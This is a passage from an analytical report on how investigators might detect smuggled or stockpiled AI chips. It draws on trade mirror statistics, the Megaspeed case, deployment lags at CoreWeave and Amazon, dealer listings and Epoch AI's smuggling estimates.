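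Other chips are shipped on to another country, and analysts look for these by comparing "mirror statistics", two countries' records of the same trade. Juniewicz reports in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Selling export-controlled chips is not illegal within China, so an importer there may have less reason to disguise a server than an exporter in Malaysia does.

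Mirror statistics often disagree for harmless reasons, however. A country usually includes freight and insurance in the value of its imports but not of its exports. Malaysia may list a server as bound for Hong Kong while China lists the same server as coming from Malaysia. Goods that pass through a free trade zone may be left out of the export figures. Freight and insurance are far too small to explain a sixfold gap, but the other two reasons might explain a good part of it.

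Malaysia has kept better records of departures since July 2025, when it began requiring permits to export, re-export or tranship high-performance American AI chips. Importing them still requires no permit. Customs officers have since found shipments with inaccurate paperwork. In June 2026 they seized 72 AI servers listed as "computer components" at Kuala Lumpur's airport, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). In October they seized 30 more, worth about $12.2 million and labelled as electric components, according to Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026).

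A search of trade data for AI servers would have missed both shipments. A search for unusually expensive components might have found them, because the October servers averaged about $400,000 each, but only if the shipper declared their true value. The Malaysian government can see every declaration in its own customs system, but its trade minister still asked Nvidia in November 2026 to identify its Malaysian buyers.

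### Megaspeed's imports and its installed chips

Megaspeed rents Nvidia chips in Malaysian and Indonesian data centres to customers including Alibaba. Its assets rose from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024, according to company filings cited in Khaleej Times' *What is Megaspeed?* (2026).

In December 2025, Bloomberg compared Megaspeed's imports of Nvidia hardware with what Nvidia's staff had found at Megaspeed's sites. Megaspeed imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, containing at least 136,000 GPUs, between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, according to the Bloomberg passages quoted in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Crypto News Navigator relays that the import figures came from Malaysian and Indonesian customs records compiled by Big Trade Data. Nvidia had catalogued servers and racks equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs at the sites. The difference is about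 50,000 GPUs, or 37% of the recorded imports. Epoch assumes that most of these were B200s, which would make them equivalent to about 111,000 H100s.

The breakdown by chip model does not quite fit these totals. More than half of the imported GPUs were Nvidia Blackwells, but Nvidia's visitors reportedly saw only a few thousand of them. The visitors would then have catalogued more than 80,000 older chips, but the customs records imply that Megaspeed had imported fewer than 68,000. Either the import records were incomplete or the two inventory figures came from different visits. If the records were incomplete, more than 60,000 Blackwells could be unaccounted for.

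American officials had worried about Megaspeed's stock before Bloomberg made its comparison. In September 2024 a BIS official visited a Megaspeed data centre in Malaysia and found Nvidia equipment still in its boxes, according to New York Times reporting summarised in *لغز Megaspeed هل وجدت الصين طريقاً سرياً إلى رقائق إنفيديا*. Officials feared the company might ship the boxes elsewhere after the inspection. They also suspected, without conclusive evidence, that some chips had already gone to China.

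Nvidia said in December 2025 that its own review had found no evidence of chip diversion, and that Megaspeed was owned and operated entirely outside China with no Chinese shareholders, according to UA.News' *US investigates Megaspeed over suspected Nvidia chip smuggling to China*. Megaspeed denied any illegal transfers. In November 2026 it said it had cooperated with US inspections and hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026).

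### What the investigations have found

Singapore's police have had the legal power to demand documents since their investigation began in February 2025, but they too have struggled to trace the servers. The companies under investigation exported the servers through Singapore to Malaysia, and the police wanted to know whether they then went elsewhere. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs wrote in *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) that declarations made in Singapore could not settle this without records from the origin and final destination countries. The ministry complained that Supermicro had cooperated little and that the US authorities had provided limited help.

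In February 2026 the police concluded that they did not have enough evidence that Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive, had committed offences over the declarations. They warned her for knowingly giving them inaccurate information about her role and barred her from returning. Their investigation of the company and six other people continues.

The US Commerce Department began its own investigation into Megaspeed in 2024, and the Justice Department later took the lead. Neither had disclosed charges against the company when they issued a joint statement in November 2026. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025, but a Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed reportedly went on receiving large shipments for eight months, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*. Nvidia says it had the Commerce Department's permission.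 Bloomberg's count stopped at November 2025, so it would not include later shipments.

In late November 2026, BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies to its Entity List, so supplying them with any item covered by US export rules requires a licence, which is likely to be refused. The rule cites a "significant risk" of diversion but does not find that any occurred, as Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out. Malaysia's trade ministry is checking customs records for re-exports. It has announced no finding and says its routine visits did not clear the company, according to The Business Times' *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports*.

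The strongest physical evidence is a single rack. In November 2026 Bloomberg reported that a Gigabyte system with 72 Blackwell chips was in a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang. The Straits Times' *Taiwan’s Gigabyte traces AI servers reportedly found in China to Malaysian customer* reports that Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server assembler, matched the serial numbers to a shipment it made to a Malaysian customer in late 2025. Gigabyte would not say whether that customer was Megaspeed. Reuters also found Chinese central bank records showing that companies linked to Huang had used up to $270 million of AI computing equipment to raise financing. Much of the equipment was listed at the same site. Even if all of it were Nvidia hardware, at Megaspeed's average import price it would amount to about 8,000 GPUs, a sixth of the gap.

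A larger but less well-supported claim is that a network including Megaspeed moved about 240,000 Nvidia chips into China. The Information made this allegation, but Reuters could not verify it, according to Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes*. The alleged shipments were of H100s, H200s and some A100s, whereas the chips missing from Megaspeed's sites seem to be mostly Blackwells, so the claim does little to confirm that the missing chips went to China.

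### Innocent explanations for the gap

Some of the 50,000 GPUs may have been waiting for installation, possibly in a warehouse that was not among the sites Nvidia catalogued. Most of the Blackwells had arrived more than six months before Bloomberg's report. That is a long wait for a company that earns its money from rentals, but power shortages can delay installation for that long. Finding uninstalled GPUs in such a warehouse would be important to a search for stockpiles, but it would not be evidence of smuggling.

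Megaspeed may also have sold some of the hardware to another operator in Malaysia or returned it to a supplier. According to Thairath Online, renting chips to Chinese companies outside China was lawful when Bloomberg published its report. Megaspeed's business with Alibaba therefore does not show that chips entered China, and if anything gives the company a legitimate reason for having bought so many.

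The comparison itself could be wrong. A server that moved from Malaysia to Indonesia would appear as an import in both countries' records, so adding the two would count it twice. Double counting would explain the whole gap only if more than a third of the imports were duplicates, which seems unlikely. Confusion over units could have a larger effect. If the import figure counted each Blackwell package as two GPUs, as Jensen Huang did for Nvidia's shipments, and the inventory did not, 68,000 imported Blackwells would be only 34,000 packages, and the gap would shrink to about 16,000. Bloomberg's published figures do not suggest such a mistake.

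Megaspeed's accounts allow a rough check on how many of its chips were in use. It reported $294 million in revenue for 2024. At $2 an hour and 80% use, the rates Epoch assumes for CoreWeave's older chips, that equals about 21,000 GPUs rented out all year. Assets of $3 billion would buy about 88,000 GPUs at the company's average import price, and a fleet that grew steadily to that size would have averaged 44,000. Megaspeed may therefore have had many idle chips in 2024, unless most arrived late in the year or it rented them out cheaply.

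### When a mismatch is good evidence

An investigator who wants to explain a gap like Megaspeed's has to fill in this balance:

unexplained chips = recorded imports − installed chips − stored chips − lawful sales and re-exports

Bloomberg's comparison supplied the first two quantities on the right. The figure of 50,000 GPUs therefore includes any that were in storage or had been lawfully sold, as well as any counting errors. The balance is much stronger evidence when both counts cover the same companies and dates in the same unit, and the inventory includes warehouses as well as data centres. Inspectors also need to match serial numbers, because a holder could show them the same servers at two sites and a count alone would not reveal it.

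A count of chips that arrived last month mostly measures how quickly chips are installed, so investigators should compare the inventory with imports older than the usual installation delay. They also need records of chips leaving the country. Malaysia's permit system makes these easier to check for shipments after July 2025, but an earlier re-export may have left only a vague customs entry.

Evidence about how many chips a buyer can store can rule out the explanation that missing chips are in storage. US prosecutors allege that the company at the centre of the Supermicro case could neither store nor use all the servers it was ordering. If they can prove this, most of those servers must have gone elsewhere, even if nobody finds them. Nobody has published a similar assessment of Megaspeed's warehouses, so Epoch's model of smuggling allows for none of Megaspeed's missing chips having gone to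 China. A full count by serial number could narrow the range of Epoch's estimate considerably if Megaspeed lets outsiders check the results.

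## When does a delay between delivery and use point to a stockpile?

Some of the GPUs missing from Megaspeed's data centres may have been waiting for installation, perhaps for more than six months, so an investigator would need to know whether a wait that long is unusual. Every large buyer has some idle chips because of the deployment lag, the time between a chip's delivery and its first use in a data centre. An idle stock is suspicious only when it is larger than this lag can explain.

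### The parts of the delay

When Nvidia records a sale, an assembler often still has to build the chips into servers and test them. A carrier then takes the servers to the buyer's country, where they may wait for customs clearance. The buyer then has to install them, connect the cooling and networking, and supply power. Epoch AI writes that it can take weeks or months to get from Nvidia's recorded sale to a working cluster.

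A lag measured from Nvidia's revenue includes time before the buyer has the chips. To estimate the buyer's own idle stock, an observer should start from the date the buyer takes possession, which a new contract can change. When Amazon began accepting some racks before they reached its data centres, its idle stock would have grown even if the date each rack went into use had not changed.

Power can be the slowest part to arrange. Singh (2026), in *Explained*, points out that securing an electricity supply can take years because of grid connections, transmission lines and approvals. This delays the use of the chips only by whatever time remains when they arrive. A grid connection that takes five years adds nothing to the lag if it is ready on the planned date, but a three-month slip just before delivery keeps every chip bound for that site idle for three more months.

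### How many idle chips are normal?

A buyer's normal idle stock follows from how quickly chips arrive and how long they wait:

normal idle stock = chips delivered per quarter × average lag in quarters

By Little's law, a standard result about queues, the average number of idle GPUs equals the delivery rate times the average lag between delivery and use. A buyer that receives 60,000 GPUs a quarter and takes 0.4 quarters (about five weeks) to switch them on will have 24,000 idle on average. If the same buyer had 150,000 idle GPUs, the average lag would be 150,000 ÷ 60,000 = 2.5 quarters, or more than seven months. The buyer would need to explain a lag that long, perhaps with a late power connection.

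The rule gives an average, which can be far from what an inspector finds on a particular day. If the 60,000 GPUs arrive in one shipment at the start of each quarter, the warehouse holds all of them for five weeks and none for the remaining eight. An inspector who came in the first week would find about two and a half times the average stock.

Growth in deliveries also affects the estimate of a buyer's normal stock. If deliveries grow 2.5-fold a year, the recent growth rate for computing power sold worldwide, their average over the past year will be about a third below the current rate. An observer who used that average would set the normal stock too low and might mistake an ordinary queue for a stockpile.

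The rule gives a rough estimate for Megaspeed. If all 50,000 missing GPUs were waiting for installation, they would be 37% of everything the company had imported since 2023. If imports were steady, the average wait would be roughly nine months to a year. Imports probably grew, which would shorten the wait, but the Blackwells' arrival dates still suggest a wait of two quarters or more.

### CoreWeave's lag in 2025

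CoreWeave provides the best public comparison. Epoch AI's model of CoreWeave's fleet uses a lag of one quarter for the first half of 2025, 0.8 quarters for the third quarter and 0.4 for the fourth. The lag runs from Nvidia's recorded sale to deployment, so it includes assembly and shipping.

The one-quarter delay is well supported. Nvidia first recorded substantial revenue from its B200 chips in late 2024, and CoreWeave made servers with them generally available in February 2025. The next model, the B300, went on sale in the second quarter, and CoreWeave deployed it in July. CoreWeave also indicated in investor presentations that there was a three-month gap between buying GPUs and earning money from them.

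Epoch's reasons for shortening the lag are weaker. It argues that holding a full quarter's chips became too expensive as CoreWeave grew. In the fourth quarter CoreWeave added 260 megawatts, enough for about 120,000 Blackwells, which would cost roughly $4 billion at Epoch's prices. CoreWeave's managers also said they had deployed more than 50,000 Blackwells within weeks of getting access to the data centres. But that covers only the time after a site was ready. CoreWeave had reported delays in the previous quarter, and chips could have been waiting throughout them.

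In 2026, Amazon accepted billions of dollars of racks before it could power them, which also weakens the argument from cost. An observer who assumes that no sensible company would do this will underestimate how many chips normally sit idle during a shortage.

Epoch's allowance of 79,000 for chips that CoreWeave had bought but not yet powered at the end of 2025 is probably in H100e. Epoch assumes that CoreWeave would add 145 to 200 megawatts in early 2026 and had already bought the chips for about 40% of it, or 58 to 80 megawatts. That is enough to power about 26,000 to 38,000 Blackwells, or 64,000 to 96,000 H100e at roughly 2.5 H100e each. The 79,000 figure falls within the H100e range but is too high to be a number of GPUs. On this estimate, 5% to 7% of CoreWeave's GPUs were idle.

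A normal range based on CoreWeave would run from 0.4 to 1 quarter. For the buyer receiving 60,000 GPUs a quarter, that means 24,000 to 60,000 idle chips. The buyer could therefore install its new chips within five weeks, keep another 30,000 in permanent reserve and still fall within that range.

### Nvidia's own inventory

Nvidia's own inventory of $21 billion at the end of 2025 was equivalent to about 1.2 quarters of sales. Dividing it by a quarter's sales of $70 billion gives only about 30%, which understates the stock because companies generally value inventory at what it cost them, while sales are at the price customers pay. Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of its products, was 74.8% in the quarter to October 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. At that margin, the products in a quarter's sales would have cost Nvidia less than $18 billion.

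Much of that inventory may have been memory, bare silicon and unfinished boards, which Nvidia has to buy early because it is growing so quickly. A rise in inventory could mean that finished chips are waiting for an export licence or that Nvidia expects to make more chips, and the total alone is not enough to tell which.

Nvidia's supply commitments are promises to buy, but they are even easier to misread as a stockpile. They rose from $119 billion to $390 billion in the six months to October 2026, mainly because of long-term memory contracts. Nvidia expects to fulfil $203 billion of the commitments in its next financial year. They mostly indicate how quickly deliveries could grow, and that growth raises the amount of idle stock Nvidia's customers normally hold.

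### Amazon's stored racks

In October 2026 Business Insider reported on internal emails about a new process at Amazon Web Services (AWS) called Early Rack Receipt. Some AWS sites in the United States had floor space for more racks but too little electricity, so finished racks went to intermediate warehouses. AWS expected to take about $5 billion of Nvidia GB300 racks through this process in August and roughly $3 billion more each month for the foreseeable future, according to TechSpot's *"Dark GPUs" at Amazon show the limits of the AI buildout* (2026).

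The $5 billion that headlines described as a stockpile was the value of racks Amazon expected to receive in one month, and the emails do not establish that all of them arrived or went into storage. Báo Mới's *Amazon mua máy chủ AI hàng tỷ USD* notes that the number of stored servers, their value and their waiting time are not public. The waiting time matters most because, if $3 billion of racks arrived each month, an average wait of one month would leave $3 billion of racks idle, and an average wait of six months would leave $18 billion.

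A long wait is plausible because the racks need so much power. Epoch puts the cost of a similar earlier rack at just under $50,000 per GPU. At $50,000 each, $3 billion buys about 60,000 GPUs, which would need up to 118 megawatts. Amazon would then have to find about 350 megawatts every quarter for these racks alone, more than CoreWeave added in its fastest quarter of 2025. Prashant Kalyanaraman, an AWS infrastructure executive, reportedly told his staff that skilled plumbers and electricians were so scarce in west Texas that Amazon would have to build housing for construction workers, who would stay for two or three years.

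According to International Business Times UK, Amazon defended keeping finished hardware near its future sites as "best business practice" and said it had systems to track the equipment. It also denied that AWS lacked an overall deployment plan, Infobae reported. But according to one of the emails, a team had no clear forecast of when its incoming racks would reach a data centre. Both accounts could be true, since a company can have an overall plan while some of its sites have no firm dates.

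Demand for Amazon's computing capacity suggests the racks are in a queue. AWS revenue grew 37% in the second quarter of 2026, and its customers had signed contracts for $496 billion of future business. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said even $220 billion of capital spending would not meet all demand in 2026. A company with customers waiting loses revenue each month a rack is in storage.

Amazon's normal idle stock will also be very large. Its plan to deploy two million more Nvidia GPUs in 2027 and 2028 works out to 250,000 a quarter. If Amazon's lag matched CoreWeave's shortest, about 100,000 GPUs would be idle at any time, and if it matched CoreWeave's longest, 250,000 would be. An idle stock that would be alarming at a small cloud company could be routine for Amazon.

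### The H200s waiting in Hong Kong

The H200s in Hong Kong are delayed for a different reason. Two people told Reuters that about 600,000 of the chips were there awaiting shipment to mainland China, CNA reported in November 2026. An H200 has the same peak arithmetic speed as an H100, so this is also about 600,000 H100e. By comparison, Epoch estimated that all Chinese customers had about 1.1 million H100e at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips.

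Beijing has let in some H200s, but slowly. If five companies each received 10,000 a quarter, the remaining stock would take three years to clear. The Information reported in July that approvals might total fewer than 200,000 chips, a third of the stock. Chinese officials wanted companies to use the H200s for training and to prefer Chinese chips for running finished models.

Besides approval, a lack of power might be an obstacle. Each company's US licence was understood to cover up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Tom's Hardware reports that Hong Kong does not have the power to run them (*First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*). At CoreWeave's power use per H100, 600,000 H200s would need almost 900 megawatts, more than CoreWeave's entire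 capacity at the end of 2025.

Reuters did not say who owned the chips. At 2024 prices they would sell for $15 billion to $19 billion. If Nvidia still owned them, they might add only $4 billion to $5 billion to its inventory, because it values them at cost. If Chinese companies had already bought them, Nvidia's past revenue would include the sales. Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* reports that Nvidia's forecast for its next quarter assumes no revenue from data-centre chips sold to China. That is consistent with either owner, because Nvidia might have booked the sales already or might expect the chips to stay where they are.

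This stock is idle under any definition, and its size and approximate location are public. Whether it is also a reserve depends on what the owners would do if they could move the chips. H200 servers sell unofficially at high prices in mainland China, which suggests that many buyers there would put them to use quickly.

### The H20 purchases of 2024 and 2025

In 2024, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent began to expect that the United States would restrict the H20 too, a slower chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with US export controls on China, and they bought as many as they could. By April 2025 they had gathered about one million, roughly a year's supply, according to Nikkei Asia reporting cited in Klotz's *Chinese companies stockpiled billions of dollars worth of Nvidia H20 GPUs*. They had asked Nvidia to deliver their full order, worth more than $12 billion, by the end of May, but the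 restriction came in April, before Nvidia could complete the order.

The million H20s come to about 150,000 H100e, a quarter of the computing power of the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong, because the H20's peak 8-bit rate is only about 15% of the H100's. This comparison understates the H20's performance when running trained models, which depends heavily on memory.

The companies clearly bought early, but we know much less about how many chips they kept idle. If they installed the H20s as deliveries arrived over the year, their warehouses may never have held more than a few months' supply. Klotz attributes the purchases mainly to demand for computing power, including from Tencent's decision to add the DeepSeek model to its WeChat app. A buyer can both fear a ban and need the chips immediately, so we can't tell from the total purchased which motive was stronger.

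The restriction also revealed unsold stock at Nvidia, which expected a $5.5 billion charge, largely because it could no longer sell its existing H20s to China. According to Epoch, Nvidia reduced the surplus by selling about $500 million of H20s to a customer outside China.

All three accumulations became public because someone with inside knowledge talked to reporters or passed them documents. No outsider appears to have found them by comparing deliveries with installations, even though each involved billions of dollars of chips. Amazon's planned $3 billion a month would be 16% of its capital spending for 2026, so the stored racks would have been hard to spot in its accounts.

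### Does Nvidia push customers to overbuy?

Ed Zitron instead attributes Amazon's full warehouses to channel stuffing. According to TechRadar's *Is the GPU stock crisis down to real shortages*, he bases this on a passage in Business Insider's report describing Amazon competing harder for scarce GPUs. He infers that Nvidia makes customers commit to very large orders or risk losing their allocation.

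The passage describes competition among buyers but does not mention any pressure from Nvidia. If Nvidia were stuffing the channel, its customers should have weak demand, and Nvidia should have to offer them easy credit or discounts. Its sales should eventually fall as customers use up the surplus. Amazon says it cannot meet demand, and Nvidia's revenue rose another 20% in the quarter to October 2026. However, rising sales do not rule out stuffing, because a supplier can keep them rising for as long as the stuffing continues.

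The claim is more plausible for smaller cloud companies, because Nvidia has reportedly increased its financing of them, and easy credit is one of the signs to look for. But Nvidia may have had another motive, since Epoch notes that it invests in neoclouds to keep a few very large customers from dominating its market. If published figures showed assemblers' inventories and Nvidia's unpaid invoices growing much faster than Nvidia's sales, chips would probably be piling up before they reached anyone who could use them.

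Zitron estimates that the chips in storage or without power equal two to three quarters' worth of Nvidia's data-centre sales. That also implies a very long lag, since it would mean that almost nothing Nvidia had sold since the spring was running. Nvidia says its hyperscale customers brought Vera Rubin systems into production in about one month, half the time they needed for the previous generation. That figure comes from the seller and probably describes sites that were ready, so the true average is likely longer. Even a one-month lag would leave about $36 billion of hardware idle across Nvidia's customers.

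### How scarcity inflates orders

Buyers can end up with too many chips without any pressure from the supplier. Suppose three cloud companies each need 100,000 GPUs, but the supplier has only 200,000 and divides them in proportion to orders. If all three order what they need, each gets about 67,000. If one of them orders 200,000 instead, it gets the 100,000 it needs and the other two get 50,000 each. The others then have reason to double their orders. Once they do, each company again gets about 67,000, and the supplier has orders for 600,000 GPUs from companies that need 300,000.

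Such orders become a stockpile only if supply catches up while the buyers are still committed to them. If the supplier could suddenly deliver all 600,000, each company would have to cancel half its order or store 100,000 GPUs it never needed. A supplier can discourage padding by requiring deposits or proof that a site will have power. A buyer that pays early to keep its place, as Amazon does, takes on more of the risk.

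Orders are therefore poor evidence of what a company holds. In January 2025 The Information reported that Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta had each ordered at least $10 billion of Blackwell racks. Epoch notes that customers cancelled or delayed at least some of these orders because the racks overheated, so anyone who had counted the orders as chips would have overstated the buyers' holdings. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had reportedly ordered more than three million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards by October 2026, and those orders may also overstate what the companies hold.

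### Telling a queue from a reserve

A long lag shows that chips are waiting but not why. The holder's behaviour is more informative, especially once the obstacle has gone.

| What to look at | Expected in a queue | Expected in a deliberate reserve |
|---|---|---|
| Destination | A named site with a date for power | No site, or a date that keeps moving without a cause |
| Powered space | Full | Available, but the chips stay in storage |
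| Age of the stock | Older chips leave first | The same chips stay while newer ones go into use |
| New purchases | Slow down when storage fills up, unless supply is scarce | Continue however many chips are waiting |
| After the obstacle ends | Stock falls within the normal lag | Stock stays about the same |

Unused data center space with power is probably the strongest sign of a reserve, because it rules out the most common innocent explanation, a lack of powered space. Even then, the holder may be missing a part, such as networking equipment, or keeping spares to replace failed servers. Continued buying is much weaker evidence, because a company that expects shortages will keep accepting chips while its warehouse fills, as Amazon's emails describe.

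Outsiders can rarely see how old a stock of chips is or which site it is meant for. Amazon's asset-tracking system presumably records both, and an auditor with access to it could compare the serial numbers in storage on two dates, perhaps six months apart. If most of the numbers had changed and the total had stayed in line with deliveries, the chips would be in a queue waiting to be installed. The auditor would need to check the total because the serial numbers would also change if a holder regularly replaced old reserve chips with new ones.

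## What do resale markets reveal about hidden holdings?

Resale and rental markets can reveal hidden chips without the holder's consent, whereas an auditor needs that consent to compare serial numbers in a warehouse. Anyone selling or renting out chips has to find customers, which leaves traces in advertisements, price quotes and brokers' memories. These traces are easiest to find in China, where selling export-controlled chips is not illegal. Someone who only stores chips leaves no market trace after the purchase, and even the purchase may go unnoticed. If designers sell about 25 million H100e in 2026, as recent growth suggests, a buyer of 100,000 H100e would account for 0.4% of the year's sales, probably too little to affect prices visibly.

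Epoch AI's study of chips smuggled into China similarly distinguishes chips sold through dealers from chips that a company smuggles for itself. Journalists can find dealers because dealers want customers, but they are much less likely to learn about a company's own scheme. Epoch guesses that 82% of smuggled chips pass through dealers and brokers, with a 90% interval of 57% to 96%. Even those chips can usually be traced only as far as the dealer, and the final buyer may store them without anyone noticing.

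### Listings

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, contains the main survey of online listings. It found 132 domestic listings for export-controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. Where sellers gave their stock, server listings averaged about 1,200 GPUs and listings for separate cards about 400. The report calculated that this implied a total of around 100,000 H100s as of December 2024, but called the data "patchy and likely unreliable".

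The total depends heavily on how the listings divide between servers and cards. At the same averages, 132 card listings would imply about 53,000 GPUs and 132 server listings about 158,000. Several brokers may advertise the same owner's chips, which would inflate the total. But the search was not exhaustive, and it would have missed dealers who sell only to people they know.

The result looks high beside the CNAS median estimate that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024. If 100,000 were still for sale in December, dealers had more than two-thirds of a year's supply unsold, which would be odd for goods in short supply. Either smuggling was well above the median, which the estimate's wide range allows, or many sellers were advertising chips they did not have.

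Some dealers sell chips they still have to find. According to Arpu's *US Export Controls Fail to Stop Flow of Nvidia AI Chips*, some sellers in China claimed they could deliver dozens of servers immediately and up to hundreds within a month. Dozens of eight-chip servers would be a few hundred chips in stock. The hundreds of servers promised within a month would come from the dealer's suppliers, so counting them as stock would overstate the holding several times over.

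A listing can still point to an idle stock that appears in no other public record. On 12 October 2026 Runli, a Chinese reseller, advertised 80 servers that it said were in Malaysia, each with eight Nvidia B300s, according to TechRadar's *A Chinese reseller is pitching Nvidia B300 servers stored in Malaysia*. A month earlier it had advertised one server of the same kind there. WireScreen, the research firm that found the advertisements, could not confirm that Runli had ever shipped restricted Nvidia chips. The 640 GPUs may have been in a warehouse, or Runli may have been looking for a buyer before it had found the servers. The advertisement at least gives investigators a company, a country and a date to check.

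### Broker interviews

Reporters who talk to dealers can learn how many chips they sell as well as what they advertise. In July 2024 The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors and spoke to 25 of them, many of whom had dozens of chips to sell each month. A month later The New York Times found nearly 100 shops claiming to sell the chips and interviewed 11. One vendor told the paper that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips from him at a time, and another described a single order for 2,000.

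A few dealers may account for much of the trade, so a reporter who interviews one in nine could easily miss the largest. The Financial Times reported that smugglers brought more than $1 billion of AI chips into China between April and July 2025. A single seller, Gate of the Era, reportedly handled almost $400 million of that.

Interviews also show that the buyers include companies with no obvious connection to AI. A broker who called himself William arranged a $120 million order of servers containing 2,400 H100s for a Chinese maker of electrical appliances. Public buyers leave procurement records. Arpu cites contracts under which two universities, in Shenzhen and Wuhan, received six servers with restricted chips. But Chinese institutions often redact such documents when they involve high-end chips.

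Dealers often know little about where their goods came from, so an investigator would have difficulty tracing chips through them to whoever had stored the chips. In Shenzhen's Huaqiangbei electronics market in November 2026, a seller offered journalists an eight-chip B300 server for about $3 million, according to eTeknix's *Nvidia B300 Servers Banned in China Are Being Sold Openly*. Dealers there said they received their servers from Hong Kong, but they often did not know the exact origin.

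### Two ways to estimate smuggling

In April 2026, Epoch combined this kind of evidence with indictments to estimate how many chips smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025. It made two estimates, one from chips leaving the authorised supply chain and one from chips on sale inside China.

The diversion model starts from public allegations, which add up to nearly 300,000 H100e. About nine-tenths of that comes from the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases. Some allegations may be wrong, and some diverted chips may never have reached China. In a more recent case, Taiwanese authorities accused nine people of arranging unauthorised exports of 130 B300 servers, of which 74 reached China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause*. Epoch therefore reduces the alleged figure, then scales up the result to include smuggling that nobody has detected:

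smuggled chips = alleged chips that really reached China ÷ share of smuggling that outsiders detect

The median result is about 530,000 H100e, with a 90% interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch's median detection rate is about 25%, so the model in effect counts roughly 130,000 of the 300,000 alleged H100e. The table applies several detection rates to both figures.

| Assumed detection rate | Total if all 300,000 alleged H100e reached China | Total if 130,000 did |
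|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 million | 1.3 million |
| 25% | 1.2 million | 520,000 |
| 60% | 500,000 | 220,000 |
| 80% | 375,000 | 160,000 |

Epoch gives the 90% range of the detection rate as 10% to 80% in its main text but 10% to 60% in a note. This discrepancy mostly affects the low end of the estimated total, which is one-third higher at a detection rate of 60% than at 80%. Choosing 10% rather than 25% changes the total much more, and there is little direct evidence to decide between them.

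Epoch based its median partly on detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). It argues that investigators who catch a repeat offender also learn about earlier shipments, so detection should be more common than for some other illicit trades. That is plausible for a large company with years of invoices, but less convincing for the many small dealers reporters met, who may leave few records.

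The resale model uses the number of dealers and how much each one sells:

smuggled chips = dealers × chips sold per dealer ÷ share of smuggled chips that pass through dealers

Epoch follows CNAS in assuming 38 to 150 dealers in 2024. It assumes a typical dealer sells 204 to 12,000 chips a year, which fits the interviews, since a few dozen chips a month comes to several hundred a year and one order for 2,000 every two months comes to 12,000. With 75 dealers selling 1,600 chips each, near the middle of both ranges on a logarithmic scale, the formula gives 120,000 ÷ 0.82, or about 146,000 chips. Doubling average sales would double the total. For 2025, Epoch widened the range of dealers to 20 to 200 because fewer reports gave a number. It also allowed for much larger sellers during the months when the United States barred Nvidia's H20.

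This model gives a median of about 700,000 H100e, with an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch averages the two models' simulated results, giving more weight to the diversion model, and gets a median of 660,000 H100e, with an interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The combined median is close to the higher of the two models' medians because both distributions have long upper tails, which pull the average up.

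Averaging the models' estimates also narrows the interval, but this is fully justified only if their errors are independent. Five cases appear in both sets of evidence, and some of the chips the Financial Times traced may be the same ones prosecutors describe in the Supermicro indictment. The models' rough agreement is therefore weaker support than agreement between two separate investigations would be.

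Other estimates do not settle the matter. An analyst at ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, arrived at about 452,000 H100e for 2024 and 2025, but he started from the CNAS figure for 2024. The Institute for Progress puts smuggling in 2026 at 276,000 chips, according to Expansión's *Contrabando de chips genera daños de hasta 2,500 mdd* (2026), but the figure comes from assuming that 4% of American companies' planned production goes to China illegally.

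In November 2026 SemiAnalysis gave a higher figure, more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware in China. Tom's Hardware divided this by the rated power of the chips alone and got 1.5 million B200s or 2.1 million H200s. If the gigawatts include the rest of the server, the total is only about 660,000 B300s or a million H100s by Epoch's power figures. Depending on what the gigawatts include and on the mix of chips, the total could be anywhere from 1 million to almost 4 million H100e. The low end is compatible with Epoch's interval, especially since smugglers had most of another year to add to the total.

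Nvidia calls smuggling "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. That may be fair as a description of Nvidia's sales, since Epoch's median estimate puts smuggled chips at about 3% of the world's AI computing capacity, but the same chips would be roughly a third of China's capacity.

### Smuggled chips and idle chips

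These figures are running totals of chips that entered China. Most of those chips may have gone straight into servers, so the totals don't measure stockpiles. Liu reports in *Nvidia’s Powerful B300 Chips Spotted on Chinese State-Owned Network* that an Israeli security firm found 32 B300s through systems linked to China Telecom's network. Those chips, smuggled or otherwise obtained against US rules, were connected to a network, not in storage.

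The deployment lag gives a rough idea of how many smuggled chips would normally be idle. Epoch's median estimate for 2025 is 480,000 H100e, or 120,000 a quarter. If buyers took between 0.4 and 1 quarter to install them, as CoreWeave did, then 48,000 to 120,000 H100e would have been idle at any time, plus whatever dealers held. Buyers who pay a large premium have a strong reason to install the chips quickly, but they may lack CoreWeave's skilled staff and support from Nvidia.

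Large idle stocks may also be unconnected to smuggling or resale. Amazon never needed to advertise its stored racks, so an observer who watched only dealers would have missed them.

### Resale prices

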